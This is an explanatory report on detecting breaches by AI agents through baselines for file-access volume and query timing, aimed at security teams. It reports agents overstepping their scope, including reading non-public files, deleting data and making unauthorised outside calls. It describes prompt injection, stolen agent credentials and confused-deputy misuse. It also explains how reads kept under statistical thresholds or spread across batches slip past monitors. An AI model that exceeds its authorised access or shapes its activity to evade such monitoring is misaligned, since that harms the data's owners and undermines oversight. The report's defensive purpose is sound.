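# Detecting Breaches from Unusual AI Agent Activity: Baselines for File-Access Volume and Query Timing

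## AI agents, their access and what a breach looks like

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as reading files or querying a database, to complete a task. Organisations use agents to handle support tickets, prepare reports, maintain software and search internal records, which requires standing access to the systems that hold the data. A breach is access that the data's owner did not intend. An outsider with a stolen key can cause one, and so can the agent itself while staying within its permissions.

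Security teams try to catch such breaches by comparing what an agent does with what it usually does. They use past records to compute a baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal activity. Activity that departs from the baseline by more than a set threshold counts as an anomaly, and the monitoring software raises an alert. Two of the simplest measures are access volume, which is how much the agent reads in a period (in files, distinct files, database rows or bytes), and the timing of its queries. An anomaly is not necessarily a breach. An agent that reads ten times its usual number of files could be copying them for a thief or compiling the quarter-end accounts.

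### How an agent gets its access

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe how an agent is usually built. Software connects a language model to tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The designer sets a goal and defines triggers, which are events that should start a run, such as a timer, a user's request or a new ticket. Once a run starts, the model proposes a step, such as searching a shared folder. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step.

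At each step, the agent accesses the file store or database through an agent identity, the account or credential it uses. Some organisations give the agent its own account, and others let it use the account of the user it works for. Agents often have wide access. IRONSCALES, an email security company, surveyed 501 IT and security professionals at US organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. Agents could reach cloud storage at 56% of those organisations, internal file repositories at 49%, and email or messaging at 49%.

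When a request arrives, the data store looks up the identity, checks whether it may open that file, and grants or refuses access. It doesn't check the purpose of the request. If a support agent may read every customer record, the check passes whether the agent opens a record to answer that customer's ticket or to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security vendor Illumio, said in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* that authorisation settles whether an identity can reach a resource, but someone still has to judge whether the activity makes sense in context.

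Tighter permissions reduce the problem but don't remove it, and many organisations have yet to tighten them. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders on behalf of Cequence, which sells controls for agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% had taken the steps to ensure this. According to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, only 34% check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action; most of the others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once and never revisited. Checking authorisation at every action would stop an agent from using a lapsed permission, but it would still allow the request that the stranger's email prompted.

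### Four routes to a breach

An agent's access can lead to a breach through a stolen credential, a planted instruction, a dishonest user or the agent's own overreach. The expected effects on file-access volume and query timing given below are inferred from how each route works. The surveys cited with them measured neither.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal an agent's key when an organisation leaves it unchanged for long periods, shares it among several agents or stores it carelessly. The thief then runs queries directly, so the agent's instructions and safeguards no longer apply. A thief usually wants a lot of data quickly and does not know when the real agent runs, so both file-access volume and query timing tend to change. A patient thief can avoid both changes by reading small amounts during the agent's normal hours. The agencies acknowledge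 that detection models that have learned normal behaviour are ineffective against an impersonator until "a confirmed anomaly surfaces".

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Query timing tends to stay normal because the agent was already running for a legitimate reason. File-access volume rises if the attacker requests a whole folder but barely changes if the attacker requests one contract. In the IRONSCALES survey, 77% of organisations reported that an agent or AI tool had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% reported a confirmed case. The survey's wording covers more than prompt injection, since acting on an unintentionally misleading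 document would also count.

A user can also misuse an agent that is working as designed. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges gets it to do what that person could not do directly. In the agencies' example, an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access, so it does both. Actions logged under a trusted agent's identity also look legitimate, which delays discovery. Such misuse raises file-access volume when the user asks for data in bulk. It changes query timing only when the user makes requests at odd hours, because each request is a valid trigger. The firewall example would change neither signal, because the agent deletes logs instead of reading them and does so during a routine patch.

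The last route does not require an attacker. An agent may meet its goal as worded while defeating the goal's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. With data, the typical case is a search that spreads too far. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) mentions an agent that was researching public medicine spending in June and got into non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. A widening search reads more files, so it is more likely to show up in file-access volume than in query timing. The run starts on its normal trigger and at its normal time, though it may last longer than usual. If the agent opens a single file that it should have left alone, neither volume nor timing changes.

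Overreach of this kind seems to be common, although the estimates come from companies that sell remedies for it. In the Cequence survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, with 29% reporting measurable harm to the business and 36% a near miss. Salt Security asked more than 380 professionals a similar question, and 49.8% confirmed or suspected an action that nobody had intended, expected or authorised, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. More than half of that group reported an unauthorised call or transaction to an outside service, and more than 40% reported that an agent had changed or deleted data. A baseline for how much an agent reads would not detect a deletion and might not detect an outgoing call.

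### From known attacks to learned behaviour

Much security software compares activity with a library of signatures, which are patterns taken from recorded attacks, so it misses any attack not yet in the library. It has little to match in the four routes, because a stolen key is identical to the genuine one and an attacker can word a planted instruction in endless ways.

Anomaly detection software learns a profile from a period of normal activity and then compares new activity with that profile, so it needs no earlier example of the attack. However, it has a high rate of false alarms and misses any attack that stays inside the normal range. If a breach is already under way during the learning period, the software will also treat that activity as normal.

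According to *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, James P. Anderson proposed in 1980 that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' actions, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype, the Intrusion Detection Expert System, which was the first to combine statistical profiles with fixed rules. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* followed in 1986, though researchers usually cite the 1987 version. Denning's model keeps a historical profile for each user. It matches every new audit record to the right profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports any anomaly. The model doesn't depend on a particular type of computer or attack, so it still describes products on sale today.

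Those products are called user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA, a term the research firm Gartner coined in 2015. The word "entity" extends the term from people to devices, applications and servers. A UEBA product might record an employee's usual sign-in hours, the systems they open and the amount of data involved, then flag a night-time sign-in from a new location. The method suits people because their days repeat. Researchers who recorded people's computer use found strong 24-hour cycles in most of them.

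### What changes when the account belongs to an agent

An agent can work at any hour, so activity at 3 am, which would look odd for most employees, means little for an agent. An executive of Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, made this point in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. An agent may also contact dozens of services within seconds during one job, so thresholds that suit a person would produce constant alerts. The user's request is only a loose guide to which files the agent will open, because the agent works out for itself how to carry it out.

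The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, because its model's output is partly random and the surrounding context changes. Two runs of the same task may therefore read different numbers of files even when nothing is wrong. A theft has to be larger to stand out when normal runs vary more.

Some agents run too briefly to show a pattern of normal behaviour. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, in an interview for a report covered by Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. A security team may see the network traffic from such a run and still be unable to tell which agent produced it. ITPro reports that in a survey for the identity company Aembit, 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity.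 Even when a team identifies the agent, it may not be able to tell whether an attacker is controlling it. Jon Baker of the security-testing company AttackIQ observed in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an attacker working through an agent might behave much like an internal agent pushing against its limits.

These difficulties are greater for some agents than for others. An agent that runs every night at two o'clock and reads the same three tables is more regular than any employee, so a query from it at noon is a strong signal. An agent that answers users' questions has no fixed schedule, and how much it reads depends on what they ask.

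### What governments advise and what organisations do

The six agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. One of them, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026), listed continuous monitoring among the main recommendations in its announcement. The guidance recommends detecting anomalies while agents run, using either rules or behavioural baselines, to trigger alerts or pauses. It also advises operators to flag differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does, and to check agents' own reports against system logs using several independent monitors. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on live monitoring and added that operators may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent. The joint guidance leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to the operator. It also asks organisations to confine agents to low-risk tasks and non-sensitive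 data, a limit that many of the deployments described above already exceed.

The most direct figures on practice come from Abnormal AI, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells a product that sets a baseline for each AI tool and agent, as Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) describes. The company surveyed cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* gives the sample size as 525.

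| Abnormal AI survey, 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Rely on anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree | over 81% |
| Keep baselines for user sign-ins | 76.2% |
| Keep baselines for AI agents | roughly half |
| "Not at all effective" at establishing normal agent behaviour | 46% |
| Very or extremely effective at it | about two in five |
| Need at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind | just over half |

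Few respondents fell between the two ratings of effectiveness. This split may reflect whether an organisation keeps agent baselines, though the published results do not connect the answers. The ratings are respondents' opinions of their own employers and do not measure how many breaches were caught or missed. About 72% of the same respondents considered their organisations better prepared to spot unusual behaviour in non-human identities than in people. Non-human identities include service accounts, which ordinary software uses to run fixed jobs such as backups, so the answer may reflect confidence about these accounts more than about agents.

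Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations struggle to define normal behaviour because they lack a good inventory of their agents. In a survey by Rubrik, a data-protection company, only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders reported full visibility into the agents in their systems, and Rubrik's researchers thought even that figure was too high, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*.

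The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles security vetting for the government, has circulated a similar figure. FedScoop reports that the agency's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center put the share of organisations with minimal or no visibility into agent activity at 44%. The number appears to come from a survey that the Ponemon Institute conducted for DTEX, which sells monitoring tools. But DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) gives 44% as the share who expect malicious use of agents to increase the risk of data theft, and "nearly half" as the share with little or no visibility. "Nearly half" is therefore the safer figure to use. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 practitioners in 354 organisations, all of which had already suffered an insider incident, and finished in September 2025, more than a year ago.

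## Recording what an agent reads and on whose behalf

Monitoring software computes a baseline from logs, so it misses unlogged reads and adds a read to the wrong baseline if the log lists the wrong agent. Both errors can occur in ordinary use because a single request passes through several systems, each with its own log.

### What each layer logs

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent which customers' contracts expire this quarter. The language model plans a search and calls a tool, a program that the agent's software can run. The tool queries the customer database, which returns 240 rows, and the model writes an answer from them. The agent may also open some of the contracts in a shared folder.

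The agent's own software is the natural place to record who made a request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, lists standard log fields for this software in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. For each run, the fields include the agent's ID and version, the conversation and the data source, but not the user who made the request, so a developer has to add that field. The text of the question and answer is optional and left out by default. OpenTelemetry has since moved its AI fields to a separate repository, so some of these details may have changed.

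At the next layer, the tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and a call ID. The arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive information. A default log would therefore show that the agent called the search tool at 10:02, but not what it searched for or how much came back. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a call as covered by the log but not recoverable from it. A volume baseline built on this log can only count calls.

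For databases, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for SQL databases client operations* recommends recording the table name and the query text, usually without the specific values the user searched for. The number of rows returned, which would best reveal a bulk read, is again optional and is missing from the log unless someone turns that field on. The software that sends the query creates these records, so if a thief steals the agent's key and connects with other software, only the database's own audit log would contain the query.

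File stores keep a different kind of log. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistant and other AI applications, an audit record contains the user, the time, the agent's ID and each file the assistant accessed. It gives each file's name, location and sensitivity label, the action taken on it, and whether the software detected a planted instruction in it. The common properties Microsoft lists don't include a count of rows or bytes, so a one-page memo and a 2,000-page archive each count as one file.

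Research tools have similar gaps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently include an agent's permissions or its links to other agents. Most logging methods run inside the agent's software, where they can record the task and the plan. Fewer intercept traffic between the agent and its tools, which captures activity the agent's software fails to log but provides less context. Only a few methods combine the two.

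### The fields of a usable record

A record needs data from all these layers to support both volume and timing baselines. The invented example below describes the sales manager's query.

| Field | Sample value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 November 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Places the read in the agent's schedule |
| Agent identity | renewals-agent, instance 7f3 | Selects the baseline |
| Requesting user | Employee 4182 | Separates one user's demands from another's |
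| Session | Conversation 9051 | Adds up reads that belong to one request |
| Trigger | Chat message from the user | Explains why the agent ran |
| Object read | Customer database, contracts table | Shows whether the agent has used this source before |
| Amount returned | 240 rows, 96 kilobytes | Measures volume |
| Sensitivity | Confidential | Ranks alerts by likely harm |
| Starting agent | None | Links a helper agent to the one that started it |

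The database can record which object the agent read and the row count, while the agent's software holds the user's identity and what triggered the run. An organisation can match the two records only if the same identifier, such as the session number, appears in both. The sample log format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one ID for the whole workflow and another for the task that called the current one. The OpenTelemetry lists have no field for the trigger. Without a record of the trigger, the software cannot distinguish a scheduled 3 am run from one that nobody requested.

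Sensitivity labels describe one file at a time, so they can miss what files reveal in combination. A list of customers and a list of discounts may each be harmless for most employees to see, but together they reveal what every customer pays. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comment on how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined.

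Investigating a breach requires more detailed records than building a baseline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It recommends that organisations deploying agents protect the logs against tampering, since an intruder who can edit a log could erase evidence of a bulk read. The strongest protection on the scale used by Nian and colleagues is a digital signature, which lets an outsider verify the records without trusting the system that produced them. In their test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a small delay for most agents.

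### Which agent read the data, and for whom

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). They argue that an organisation should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, that the action should stay within what that person delegated, and that the person should be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The NIST draft, which also asked how to link agents' actions to human authorisation, drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

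Attribution is hardest when an agent acts under a user's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that logs often fail to distinguish the agent's requests from the user's own. The user's baseline then includes the agent's reads. Someone who opens 40 files a day by hand and another 400 through an agent appears to read 440. A thief with that person's password could take hundreds of files a day without exceeding the baseline. The agent also has no baseline of its own.

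A credential that names both the user and the agent solves this problem. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a design in which the agent first obtains a token, a signed digital pass, for the user. The agent then exchanges this for a second token, in which the organisation's sign-in server keeps the user's name and adds the agent's. Each further agent in a chain adds another level to the token, so the last token lists them all. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, marks in its logs whether an identity belongs to an agent. But agents' sign-ins may appear in any of four separate logs, so a team that reads only one will undercount them.

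When several agents share one account, their combined activity hides a change in any one of them. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) lists running every agent under the same account as a recurring mistake on Salesforce's agent platform, where standard logs also fail to link an agent's action reliably to the person who requested it. Obsidian sells tools that address both problems. Suppose ten agents each read 200 files a day through one account. If one of them triples its reading to 600 files, the account's total rises from 2,000 to 2,400, a 20% increase that could easily pass for normal variation. Unusual query times are also harder to spot, because ten agents with different schedules may leave the account with no quiet hours in which an extra query would stand out.

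Agents that run for only seconds have the opposite problem. If an organisation issues a new identity for every run, each run looks like a new agent and never gets past the warm-up period, the first days when an agent's baseline has too little data to be reliable. Microsoft's logs include a "blueprint" ID, which identifies the template behind each agent identity, so a team can compute one baseline for the template and compare every run with it. This works when the runs do similar jobs, but otherwise the pooled baseline will be as loose as that of a shared account.

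Agents can also start other agents. In an example from Nian and colleagues, Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data, and the log names only B. Suppose an agent normally starts one helper that reads 100 files, but a planted instruction causes it to start five. Each helper still reads 100 files, so none exceeds its baseline, even though the total for the request has risen to 500. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, requires every log entry to identify who requested, planned and carried out the action. That information is lost if the main agent's log contains only a summary of a helper's output.

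Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, proved that investigators cannot, in general, restore the missing links afterwards by matching times and tools, because identical logs can fit more than one assignment of actions to requests. In one of their examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. The logs don't show which way of grouping these five events is right. Grouping them by time suggests one job, grouping by tool suggests two, and grouping by trace, an identifier that follows a chain of connected calls, suggests five.

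Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. The actions that followed from a single user's grant of authority were split across a median of 35 unconnected traces in one type of workflow, 55 in another and one in a third. They propose a gateway between agents and tools that attaches the same ID to every call made under one grant and links the IDs of helper agents to the original. The gateway records only the calls that pass through it. It also cannot distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's, so after a prompt injection the record still lists the user whose request was under way.

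### Choosing a count for volume

After attributing each read to an agent, a team has to decide what to count. Depending on the measure, a large theft can look small or a harmless fault can look enormous. The invented figures below describe an agent with access to a database of 60,000 customers and a folder of 2,000 files.

| Activity | Read operations | Distinct files or tables | Rows | Data returned | Share of the store |
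|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up 300 customers one at a time on a normal day | 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.12 MB | 0.5% |
| Runs one query that returns 50,000 customers | 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 20 MB | 83% |
| Opens 1,500 contracts once each | 1,500 | 1,500 | – | 75 MB | 75% |
| Opens one price list 5,000 times because of a fault | 5,000 | 1 | – | 100 MB | 0.05% |
| Opens one training video | 1 | 1 | – | 400 MB | 0.05% |

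The query for 50,000 customers takes most of the database in a single operation. A count of operations would make it look quieter than a normal day, and a count of distinct tables would not change. The query does stand out when measured by rows, bytes or share of the store. However, bytes are a poor guide across mixed files, because the video returns more than five times as much data as the 1,500 contracts. Counting read operations also ranks the faulty price-list loop above either bulk read.

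Distinct files are therefore the better count for a shared folder, and rows returned for a database. Both need a total for each session or day as well as for each operation, because an agent can fetch 50,000 customers in 500 batches of 100 rows without any single batch looking unusual. A row count also can't distinguish 50,000 different customers from the same 500 customers read 100 times. Separating these cases would require logging the identifier of every row, which is expensive to store and creates another sensitive file.

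The share of a store's files that an agent reads is easier to interpret than a raw count, because 1,500 files is most of a folder of 2,000 but a tiny fraction of an archive of ten million. Calculating the share requires a clear boundary around each store and a current total of its files. Even a small share can contain the most valuable documents.

Rows returned can also differ greatly from rows examined. If the agent asks for the average value of all contracts, the database examines every contract and returns one row. Little information leaves the database, so rows returned is the better measure of possible theft. An attacker can exploit this by asking for many averages over small groups until the answers reveal individual values. This would increase the number of queries, which is a reason to record the query count as well as the row count.

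### Limits and legal duties

A fuller log is also a more attractive target because it gathers sensitive material from many systems in one place. OpenTelemetry omits prompts and outputs by default, citing storage costs and regulation among its reasons. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log.

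A company that supplies agents to other businesses may have agreed not to inspect its customers' prompts or files. It can still measure access volume and query timing by counting reads and recording when they happen. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that does this without needing to inspect prompts or file contents. However, the supplier cannot judge whether a read suited the request, because it is not allowed to see the request.

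A log that records the requesting user also shows when that person works and what they look up, which raises a question of employee privacy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, such a log is personal data, so the employer needs a lawful basis for keeping it and must limit it to what its purpose requires. One way to limit it is to store a code in place of the user's name and look up the name only after an alert. The software can still keep a separate baseline for each code.

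Vendors' audit logs may omit some events or fields, so an empty log does not prove that an agent read nothing. Microsoft charges for each record in its audit logs for other companies' AI applications and keeps the records for 180 days. A team that relied on these logs could not compare an agent's activity during this year's annual accounts with its activity during last year's.

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information. This requirement has applied to most providers and insurers since April 2005. The rule doesn't specify which fields to log or set any thresholds. Because it concerns activity in the system, it applies when an agent opens a patient record, just as it does when a nurse opens one.

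Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that only searches a company's contracts usually would not. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

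## Measuring normal file-access volume and flagging spikes

To decide when to raise an alert, monitoring software totals logged reads over a fixed period and scores the result against the typical value and variation of earlier totals. The choices made at each step determine how much a thief can take unnoticed.

### From a count to an alert

The counting period is usually an hour, a day or a session. An agent that reads about 40 files a day needs a daily total, because most of its hourly totals would be close to zero and one request for six documents would look like a spike. Hourly totals are better for an agent that reads thousands of rows an hour, since a day's ordinary reading could hide a ten-minute bulk copy. However, hourly totals require 24 tests a day instead of one, and each test can produce a false positive. With a daily period, the software can keep a running total and raise the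 alert as soon as it crosses the day's threshold, rather than waiting until midnight.

The history consists of the same agent's totals from earlier periods, excluding the period under test. If the software includes the new total, a large spike inflates the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. This can make an alert impossible, because no value in a set of n values can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten days the limit is 2.85, so an agent could read an entire archive on the tenth day without crossing a threshold of 3.

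The usual centre is the mean. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a day's total and the mean. The z-score expresses the new total in those units:

z = (new total − mean) ÷ standard deviation

An average day scores 0, and a day three standard deviations above average scores 3. If daily totals followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, a score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 days. A company with 1,000 such agents would still get one or two false positives a day.

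Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* uses the example of a fictitious employee, Emma Martin, who copies customer data before leaving for another company. Martin is a human user, but Salesforce presents the method as suitable for AI agents too. Her account normally averages 99 rows retrieved a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. On 2 March it retrieves 4,151 rows, which is 4,052 above the mean. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives a z-score of about 111.

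Any sensible threshold would catch a jump of that size. But with a threshold of 3, the alert would start at 209 rows, so a more patient thief could take about 109 extra rows every day. The thief would need about 37 days to collect what Martin took in one.

Salesforce's published code also misses spikes from accounts whose standard deviation is zero, because it sets their z-score to 0 to avoid dividing by zero. This gap matters more for agents than for people. An agent that retrieves exactly 500 rows every night has a standard deviation of zero, so it would score 0 on the night it retrieved 50,000. Setting a minimum standard deviation, such as a few per cent of the mean, closes the gap.

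Some tools flag activity above a fixed multiple of the average, without accounting for how much it normally varies. NabaOS, an open-source agent system, raises an alert when an agent's tool calls in the current hour exceed three times its hourly average. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* gives the example of 18 calls against an average of five, which is 3.6 times normal and counts as medium severity. Ratios are easy to explain, but they treat steady and erratic agents alike. An agent that reads between 195 and 205 files every day could read 590 without an alert, while one that usually makes two calls an hour but regularly jumps to 20 could set off frequent alerts.

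Fixed limits on bursts have a similar problem. The *Anomaly Detection* documentation for Aegis, another open-source tool, gives a default limit of ten actions in 60 seconds alongside a ratio of five. An ordinary coding agent can exceed that limit. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyzed 4,265 real coding-agent sessions, found a median of 4.9 seconds for the model's part of a step and 0.1 seconds for the tool's. An agent working steadily at that pace would complete about 12 steps a minute.

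A commercial baseline may count something other than file reads. One Microsoft detection compares an agent's number of sign-ins with its usual frequency, so an agent that signs in once and then copies a whole folder would not trigger it. A separate detection covers access to resources the agent doesn't usually use, but it wouldn't apply if the agent opened that folder every day.

### When one busy day distorts the baseline

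The mean and standard deviation work badly when an agent has occasional very busy days. Suppose an agent's daily file reads on 13 ordinary days, sorted from lowest to highest, are 37, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41, 41, 42, 42, 43, 44 and 45. On the last day of the month, it also helps prepare the accounts and reads 400 files. The next day, someone uses the agent to copy part of a folder, and the day's total is 200.

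The mean of the 14 days is about 67 files, although no day's count was between 46 and 399. The standard deviation is about 96, almost all of it due to the month-end day. The theft therefore scores (200 − 67) ÷ 96, or 1.4, and passes as normal. Crossing a threshold of 3 would have taken 355 files.

The median resists this distortion because one extreme day hardly moves the middle value. In the example, the median is 41. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find it, the software calculates each day's distance from the median and takes the median of those distances. Here, 13 of the distances lie between 0 and 4, the other is 359, and their median is 1.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation when data follow the normal distribution, which gives 2.2. The theft then scores about 71.5.

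| Baseline | Centre | Spread | Threshold | Alert starts at | Score for 200 files | Score for 400 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, all 14 days | 67 | 96 | 3 | 355 files | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Median and scaled MAD, all 14 days | 41 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 49 files | 71.5 | 161 |
| Mean and standard deviation, month-end day left out | 41 | 2.3 | 3 | 48 files | 70 | 158 |

The median and MAD also flag the month-end day, with a higher score than the theft, because the count alone can't show what caused a rise.

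*The Detection Engineering Baseline*, by brandontlyons, attributes the threshold of 3.5 to the statisticians Iglewicz and Hoaglin. The guide applies the method to synthetic cloud logs with a planted bulk read of about 620 events in one day. The planted day helped pull the mean up to 114.7, against a median of 82. A threshold built from the median and MAD came to 320.7 events, and only the planted day crossed it. Finding a single large spike in artificial data is an easy test, but the example shows that the threshold stays stable when an outlier enters the history. A team can therefore recalculate it every week without one bad week loosening it.

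An alert can be too sensitive when daily totals vary little. In the 14-day example, the alert starts at 49 files, only eight more than the median, so an agent that opens ten extra files for a slightly harder question would trigger it. Teams can require a minimum rise, such as 50 files, as well as a high score. The MAD also needs a minimum value, as the standard deviation does, because it falls to zero whenever more than half the days have the same total, which is common for scheduled agents.

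The MAD also assumes that totals spread about equally above and below the median. Access volume often has a long upper tail, because an agent can't read fewer than zero files but can read thousands. brandontlyons suggests taking the logarithm of each total plus one before scoring it. On that scale, a rise from 100 files to 1,000 is about as large as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The logarithm reduces false positives on busy days but makes a large theft look less extreme.

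### Thresholds for bursty agents

A few agent sessions make far more tool calls than most. *TraceLab* covers 43 people who used the coding agents Claude and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents made a median of 25 tool calls per session and a mean of 101.4. One session in ten had more than 176 calls, and one in a hundred had more than 1,438. These calls include running commands and editing as well as reading, so they are only a proxy for access volume. The sessions come from normal use, with no known breach among them.

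One response is to set the threshold at a percentile, such as the 99th, which 99% of past periods did not exceed. This makes no assumption about the shape of the data. However, about 1% of normal periods will always exceed the threshold, so a company with 500 agents and daily totals would get about five false positives a day. If the tail is long, a thief could also access many files without being flagged. In the *TraceLab* data, a hijacked session could make 1,000 calls, 40 times the median, and remain below the 99th percentile. A short history makes the problem worse, because with only 14 days the 99th percentile lies close to the highest total, which was 400 files in the example above.

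A percentile cutoff also doesn't show how far a total exceeds it. brandontlyons points out that a total just above the 95th percentile and one far beyond it both count as "above". The response team would have to look up the raw numbers to decide which alert to investigate first.

Count models estimate how likely each total is. The simplest is the Poisson model, which assumes that reads happen independently at a constant average rate. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, equals its mean. If the variance of the observed counts divided by their mean is near 1, the counts fit the model, and a much higher ratio means they are too bursty for it. In *Malware in the Future?* (2017), the ratio for weekly counts of security events was 15.29.

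Agents can fail the check by being too regular or too bursty. On the 13 ordinary days in the example, the variance is about an eighth of the mean, so the agent is too regular for the Poisson model and a Poisson threshold would be too loose. Agents that answer users' questions are more likely to be too bursty, because one question may need two files and the next may need 60.

The negative binomial model suits bursty counts. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013), a medical statistics paper, describes it as a Poisson model whose rate varies. An extra parameter, φ, sets how much the rate varies, and the variance equals the mean plus φ times the mean squared. Very low and very high counts are therefore more common than in a constant-rate Poisson model with the same mean.

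The choice of model can greatly change the alert threshold. Suppose an agent reads 41 files a day on average, and the alert should trigger on no more than one normal day in 1,000. The threshold is 63 files under the Poisson model, but 159 under a negative binomial model with φ at one third, where the variance is nearly 15 times the mean. If the agent's activity does vary that much, the Poisson threshold would produce many false positives. The higher threshold avoids most of them, but a thief could take about 100 extra files on an average day without triggering an alert.

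Some agents do nothing on many days. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models how people use subscription software, recommends a hurdle model when separate causes determine whether someone uses a service and how much they use it. For an agent, one part of the model would estimate the chance that it runs on a given day, and the other how much it reads when it does. Without this split, idle days would lower the average and make an ordinary working day look like a spike.

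Reads also tend to cluster within a day, because one useful search result leads an agent to open several more files. A self-exciting model represents this by letting each event briefly raise the expected rate of further events. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) fitted such models to people's network activity. One version fitted a large sample of users well without a separate term for daily cycles. The paper proposes an alert when the estimated rate exceeds a set level, and predicts that more realistic models will reduce false positives. Agents' bursts may follow different patterns from people's, so a team would need to refit the model to agents' logs.

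A loose threshold is less of a problem if the next check takes little work. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which light statistical models only select unusual sessions, and a second layer analyses them in more depth. A false positive at the first layer then uses some computing time but doesn't take up an investigator's time.

### Splitting the count by task, table and type of agent

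An agent's daily total of file reads varies partly with how much work it receives. Suppose a support agent reads about four files per ticket. It reads 40 files on a day with ten tickets and 400 when a service failure brings in 100, a tenfold rise with no change in reads per ticket. Now suppose that one of the 100 tickets contains a planted instruction and the agent reads 150 files for it. The daily total rises from 400 to 546, an increase of 37% that could pass for normal variation. The spike would be clear if reads were counted per ticket, because the usual number is about four.

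Tool-call counts still have a long tail when they are measured by task. In the *TraceLab* data, agents made a median of two tool calls per user request, but 1% of requests involved more than 113, about 57 times the median. The ratio for whole sessions is almost the same. However, counting by task allows a lower alert threshold. At the 99th percentile, an alert would start at 114 calls for a single request, compared with 1,439 for a session.

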